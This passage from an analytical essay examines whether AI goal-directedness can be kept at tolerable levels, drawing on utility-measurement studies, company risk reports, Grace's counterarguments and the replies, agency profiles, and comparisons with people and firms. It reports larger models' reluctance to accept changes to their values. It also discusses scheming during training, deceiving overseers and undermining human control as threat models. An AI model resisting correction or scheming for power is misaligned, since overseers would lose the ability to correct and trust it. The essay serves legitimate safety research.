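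They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model chooses x over y with probability

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. If each variance is 0.125, it does so 98% of the time.

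This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses settled every comparison.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. In 20 scenarios with two starting states and two end states, the value they gave a starting state depended more on where it would probably lead. This effect disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and more than 60% of the time the largest models named the option with their highest utility.

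Larger models were more opposed to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, but attitudes to other kinds of power showed no trend with model size. Larger models were also less willing to accept large changes to their own values, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present-day models actively resist such changes.

A model can give consistent answers without having a goal. If researchers asked models which of two cities has more people, larger models would produce fewer cycles because they know more about cities, but this wouldn't be evidence that they want cities to grow. Larger models may likewise know more about how people rank outcomes, and repeat that ranking. The study found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and tentatively attributes this to overlapping training data. That fits the explanation that the models are repeating a ranking they learned,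 though such a ranking could still guide what an agent does.

The forced choice also makes it hard to tell a strong preference from a weak one. A model that barely distinguishes two outcomes but always picks the same one looks as decisive as a model with a strong preference. The method therefore measures how orderly a model's preferences are but provides little evidence of what the model would give up to satisfy them.

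### How both findings can be true

Mazeika and colleagues look at all of a model's choices between outcomes, while Hägele and colleagues look only at departures from a right answer. Suppose a small travel-booking model says it prefers trains to flights 70% of the time, and a larger one says so 95% of the time. In 100 bookings, the small model misreads the date in the same way 30 times and makes 10 other errors that follow no pattern. The larger model never misreads the date and makes 5 errors that follow no pattern. The larger model has steadier stated preferences and makes fewer errors, but a larger share of its errors are random.

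Task length may matter too. Choosing between "A" and "B" takes little reasoning, like the easy questions on which Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models made more consistent errors. Their tests of attitudes suggest that this consistency may not hold when models reason for longer. When models answered questions about matters such as self-preservation in their own words, their answers varied more on questions that took more reasoning. A model could therefore have orderly preferences in short answers and still pursue them erratically over a long task.

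### What this means for a system that only predicts

Neither study tested a Predictor, but a Predictor's errors can also combine a consistent bias with random scatter. For harms that build up over many answers, a small bias can matter more than a large scatter. In the earlier example, 1,000 answers each add 0.01 nats to the log-odds of a disaster. If each answer also has an independent random error of about 0.1 nats in either direction, the squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.01, so error-incoherence is 99%. Over the 1,000 answers, the random errors mostly cancel and typically total about 3 nats in either direction, while the bias adds 10 nats. A score of 99% is therefore no evidence that a system stays within a limit such as A_safe = 1.

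Measuring error-incoherence in a Predictor would also be difficult. The measure requires a right answer, and nobody can compute the exact posterior for most questions of interest. A network that always gives the same probability for the same question has no variance, so its error-incoherence is zero even if its errors form no pattern across questions. Testers could vary the wording or train the network several times from different random starts, which is closer to how statisticians normally use the split between bias and variance. But if each training run produced a Predictor with a different preference, the comparison would count those preferences as variance, even though whichever Predictor was deployed would follow its own preference every time.

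The preference test doesn't transfer directly to a Predictor either, because consistent forecasts of which outcomes people would choose would only show that it understood people well. A more informative test would check whether its errors follow a utility function, for example by overstating the chance of outcomes that keep the system running and understating the chance of others. Repeating this test with larger versions would show whether the bias shrinks with scale. Neither study answers that question or links its measure to a probability of harm.

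### Company practice relies on limits to ability

Developers currently rely more on what their models can't do than on how weakly the models pursue goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and propensities (behavioural tendencies) could change suddenly with scale.

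The evaluation nonprofit METR assessed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, though only as their best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the success of alignment training or safeguards. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence.

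If a system would be unlikely to cause the harm even when using all its abilities to do so, a developer can argue that it is safe without measuring its goal-directedness. But this argument stops holding as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

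Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also bases its misalignment threshold on ability. In version 3.1, from April, a model reaches the threshold if its instrumental reasoning makes it stealthy and aware enough of its situation that, without further precautions, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The previous version, from September 2025, described its instrumental reasoning levels as exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

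Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework has such criteria. The company treats the risk from a model below all the framework's levels as acceptable. If a model reaches the misalignment level, the company can still accept the risk if precautions have reduced it enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed for significant harm. The second option resembles a threshold claim, but the framework gives no scale or cut-off for propensities. A highly capable Predictor might well reach the misalignment level, and its developers would then need both a scale and a cut-off.

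## People and firms as evidence of how much is tolerable

There is no measured cut-off for propensities, so some writers have used people and firms to estimate a rough one. People pursue goals, but they also forget them, change them and act against them, and most people do little harm. Firms pursue profit more steadily, and governments mostly restrain them. A capable AI system that pursued goals no more consistently than people and firms do might be tolerable too. The cut-off would then be well above zero, and a Predictor with a slight propensity to pursue goals would probably be far below it.

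### Uncertain pressures and an uncertain bar

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) examines roughly this argument: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be disastrous for people, and they will be able to take control. Grace objects that "goal-directed" may change meaning between steps. Buyers want systems that get things done, but the step about disaster requires something closer to a utility maximiser, the perfect optimiser of the power-seeking theorems.

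Grace calls a system a pseudo-agent if it pushes towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. Perfect maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can do, so people are pseudo-agents at best. Grace imagines a spectrum that starts with a thermostat. A cleverer thermostat might also control the windows. Much further along, a system might renovate the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68°F. People might not be very far along this spectrum, but Grace thinks they already resemble maximisers enough to be alarming.

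A "weak pseudo-agent" is less like a maximiser than a person is. Grace's example is a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. It makes a tidy house much more likely, but it doesn't look for new ways to tidy, and none of its rules would lead it to make itself more consistent.

Grace expects economic pressure both for and against goal-directedness. A system that can take an objective and work out the steps saves its user effort. But employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's interests in surprising ways. If strong maximisers have bad side effects, Grace thinks buyers will probably choose something weaker. They will probably still choose more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

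Another supposed pressure is that inconsistent agents have a reason to correct themselves. Grace doubts that the corrections always help. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it lowers the value of oranges to match pears. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than successful corrections, but isn't sure.

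So it is unknown both how strong the pressures towards goal-directedness are and how much goal-directedness would be dangerous. A system with no more goal-directedness than a rock presumably wouldn't cause a disaster, and Grace supposes for the sake of argument that a utility maximiser would. Where the danger starts between the two is an empirical question. A threshold claim without a harm curve has the same gap, and Grace doesn't offer a curve either. The essay concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but not an overwhelmingly likely outcome.

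Grace also repeats the original argument with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations are goal-directed, their goals differ from humanity's, and they can do far more than any individual can. By the same reasoning, they would take control of the future, yet few people think they will. Grace says that if this is because corporations are made of people, or aren't clever or coherent enough, the argument about AI needs to include those conditions.

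In 2022, Grace suggested that if the pressures toward goal-directed AI were weak, demand would be mostly for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. The industry's present focus on agents suggests that the economic pressure is stronger than in that scenario. It is still just as uncertain how much goal-directedness is tolerable.

### Hard objectives and self-modification

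The main reply to Grace, Jenner and Treutlein's (2022) *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, doesn't rely on the idea of a maximiser. Jenner and Treutlein call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective. They agree that such a system can be safe if the objective is to drive a car from one place to another. But people will also want AI to do things that all of humanity currently can't, and a system that does them has to find new ways to do so. They expect most of these ways to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes objectives harder, since an election is more difficult to win when the other side has a powerful AI system too.

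Jenner and Treutlein's argument bases the threshold on how hard a system's tasks are instead of how strongly the system is driven. They also apply it to a person working with a question-answering system, so a Predictor's low goal-directedness wouldn't keep the pair below the threshold. The claim about routes is the argument's weak point, because a new proof of a hard theorem can be a route that nobody had thought of without needing anyone's money or cooperation. They acknowledge that their view of the most important objectives, such as preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI, rests on fuzzy intuitions rather than crisp quantitative arguments.

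They reply that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because it employs a small share of the world's people, who only partly want the same things and struggle to coordinate. This seems right, and it supplies the conditions that Grace asked for. It also means that firms have been tolerable because of limits that AI systems may not share.

A second reply, *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, accepts that the first advanced AI systems may be pseudo-agents but expects them to modify themselves until they see nothing left to fix. By then they would look coherent to us too, because they would be better than we are at spotting inconsistencies. It concedes that Grace's picture is more plausible if AI improves gradually, with many pseudo-agents building the next generation and buyers rewarding reliability. On this view, a system's present level of goal-directedness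 matters less than whether it can change that level, so a safety case based on a low level would need to show that the system can't raise it.

### Several dimensions and no single order

A bar at "human level" assumes that we can place people and AI systems on one scale. The *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* leaves open whether that is possible, since some pairs of systems may not be comparable. One of the works it surveys is a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who breaks goal-directed agency into six abilities, each a matter of degree:

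- Self-awareness is understanding that one is part of the world and affects it.
- Planning is considering many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism is choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale is sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence is being united behind the plan judged best.
- Flexibility is adapting the plan as circumstances change.

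A calculator probably has none of these. A satellite navigation system is slightly consequentialist, because it reroutes drivers around traffic. Ngo suggests that a question-answering system could be highly capable but lack planning or consequentialism. This is roughly the kind of system that the designers of a Predictor hope to build.

Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) proposes an agency profile with five dimensions. The most basic is goal-directedness, which means seeking certain states in many situations and maintaining them despite interference. Autonomy is acting without a prompt and learning from experience, and efficacy is affecting the world without help. Planning is working out long sequences of steps, and intentionality is acting for reasons that one can reflect on. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, has very little efficacy but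 scores high on the other four dimensions.

Dung sets a low minimum for goal-directedness, which even bacteria meet because they reliably avoid harmful substances. Dung also thinks that the best way to predict a large language model that has only learned to predict text is to treat accurate prediction as its goal. A Predictor might meet the minimum for the same reason, so it could be wrong to claim that it is "not an agent at all", even if it is very safe.

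On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems can't be ranked this way. For example, a stubborn system might make 1,000 attempts at some harm before giving up, but plan so badly that each has a 0.01% chance of success. A crafty system might try only once, with a 10% chance. The stubborn system is more persistent and the crafty one plans better, so neither has more agency.

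| System | Attempts | Success per attempt | Chance of harm, no oversight | Chance of harm if people stop the system after half of its failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.02% |
| Crafty | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Without oversight, a persistent system that plans poorly can be about as dangerous as a less persistent one that plans well. If people tolerate a 1% chance of harm, the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success per attempt can be at most about 0.01. A system that tries 1,000 times can have a success rate of at most 0.001%, while one that tries once can have a rate of 1%. Separate limits on attempts and success rate don't work well, because a system allowed both 1,000 attempts and a 1% success rate would almost certainly cause the harm.

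The last column shows that the boundary also depends on the surroundings. Oversight makes the stubborn system 500 times safer but does nothing about the crafty one, which makes only one attempt. A boundary based on experience with clumsy agents could therefore be far too lenient for skilful ones.

Dung thinks at least four of the five dimensions affect the risk that an AI system takes power. Without efficacy, for example, the system depends on people who can stop helping once they notice a problem. But Dung warns that low scores on autonomy and efficacy don't rule out disaster, since a system might deceive people or find ways to raise those scores. The profile doesn't assign a probability of harm to any combination of scores. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on a draft of the literature review, had a similar doubt about defining goal-directedness by how well goals explain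 behaviour. Shah thought the definition captured what people mean by the word but might not tell us much about AI risk.

### Messy goals

People may also differ from imagined AI agents in how their goals are built. Joe Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* (2023) describes a clean design as having a separate slot for the goal and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. In a messy design, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and the system's goals can't be neatly separated from its know-how.

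Carlsmith puts people somewhere in the middle. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, often on the first try, but may also take a cookie only because the jar is there. Messiness can help, as when a bond trader with good instincts beats one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts might fail in another market. Carlsmith therefore expects even somewhat superhuman AI systems to remain messy to some extent.

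Carlsmith considers messy goals "quite compatible" with worries about power-seeking, and gives humans as the example. The example is a good reason to reject a rule that only clean maximisers are dangerous. It doesn't show how messy a system has to be before the danger becomes small, and Carlsmith doesn't try to say.

How much goal-directedness is tolerable may depend on the harm. Carlsmith suggests that scheming, in which a system behaves well during training as a strategy for gaining power later, may take cleaner goal-directedness than being helpful does. A helpful assistant can get by with good habits, but a schemer has to be ready to drop them when it has a chance to gain power. Mixed-up values can also make pretending harder. Carlsmith imagines an animal lover who works on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. However hard this person tries, someone who enjoys the work will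 probably do it better. A developer might therefore tolerate more messy goal-directedness when the worry is a long deception than when it is a quick grab for resources.

### A survey of hot messes

Before working with Hägele and colleagues on error-incoherence, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) studied whether more intelligent agents are also more coherent, meaning more single-minded. He recruited 14 acquaintances who had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One person both wrote a list and ranked intelligence, but nobody ranked both qualities. Sohl-Dickstein shuffled the lists and didn't tell the participants the hypothesis.

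One group ranked entities by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behaviour, how consistent their goals were, and how far they were from being a "hot mess" that undermines itself. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, the entities this group ranked as less coherent tended to be those another group ranked as more intelligent. Machine learning models were judged far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that building very intelligent AI is unlikely to result in superhuman pursuit of a wrong goal.

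Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot, and the participants disagreed widely about coherence, though not about intelligence. They may have found the goals of cleverer creatures harder to understand. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and still look erratic to someone who can't follow what it is doing. The results are therefore better evidence of how a few scientists use the word "coherent" than of how consistently anything pursues its goals.

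Even if the ranking were accurate, we could infer little about danger from it. Sohl-Dickstein notes that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total ability grows tenfold while that fraction falls from 80% to 40%, effective ability still grows fivefold. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gave two examples of the same point. Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do far more. A young civilisation of orcas would be safer beside a nematode worm than beside humans, even if the worm is more coherent.

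Other readers had objected on similar grounds in 2023. A reply in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an online discussion of the survey, said the argument seemed to assume that only a more coherent agent can harm a weaker one. Jakub, in *Notes on "the hot mess theory of AI misalignment"*, proposed asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. That would be closer to a measure of risk, but a threshold claim needs to consider both how much influence a system has and what the influence is for.

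### From tolerable people to tolerable machines

The inference from people to AI fails if people are tolerable mainly because they are weak. On Everitt's scale, the risk of a harm that almost never happens by chance is about g × m, where g is the agent's score for pursuing the harm and m is its chance of causing it with full effort. A person with g = 0.1 and a one-in-a-million chance of causing some catastrophe with full effort would pose a risk of one in ten million. An AI system with the same g and a 10% chance would pose a 1% risk. Experience with people only limits g × m, so it doesn't show that g = 0.1 is safe in agents of any capability.

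As with the claim that imitators are safe, a problem here is the lack of people who have had a realistic chance of total control. Even if 100 people had the chance and all declined it, we could only conclude, by the rule of three, that the rate of taking it is below about 3%. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, describes a related argument that people who get along in the present world might choose outcomes that others find catastrophic if they had far more power. It also gives a counterargument that this applies to anything that empowers people, not only AI.

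The evidence is much worse at the scale of a country. Dictators have had millions of people killed, despite having ordinary human impulses, habits and changes of mind. They may have been more single-minded than most people, but nothing suggests they were close to perfect maximisers. Ordinary human goal-directedness is evidently not low enough to be safe in someone with great power and few checks. Ngo adds that humans came to dominate the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead, because many people each extended their own influence a little. Limiting how far ahead each AI system plans might not prevent many systems from collectively gaining similar dominance.

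The checks on people and firms could also apply to AI. A firm needs staff, customers, banks and courts, and a person who breaks the law usually has neighbours who object. Grace argues that power comes largely from a place in society, and that a genius in the Stone Age would have struggled to get a pot of water. An AI system would likewise depend on the money, rights and positions that people gave it, and they could choose to give it little. This is probably the strongest part of the case for tolerance, but it supports keeping those checks in place, not any particular limit on goal-directedness. It is also weaker for a system that, like the crafty one, rarely fails where anyone can see.

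Copying an AI system also weakens the protection that honest colleagues provide. Suppose one person in 1,000 would abuse a certain position of trust. An organisation that fills 1,000 such positions with different people can expect one abuser and 999 colleagues who might notice. If it fills them with copies of one AI system that has the same one-in-1,000 chance of being an abuser, the expected number is still one, but there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 are abusers. For 1,000 people chosen independently, that chance would be 10^-3,000.

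A Predictor would be more like an adviser than a dictator, and it would probably score far below any human adviser on planning and autonomy. But human advisers lean in different directions. If 10,000 advisers each shift their clients' decisions by about one percentage point in independent directions, the average shift is typically about 0.01 points. One Predictor with a one-point lean, advising all the same clients, would shift the average by the full point. A lean that is tolerable in a single adviser could therefore be too large in a system that advises everyone.
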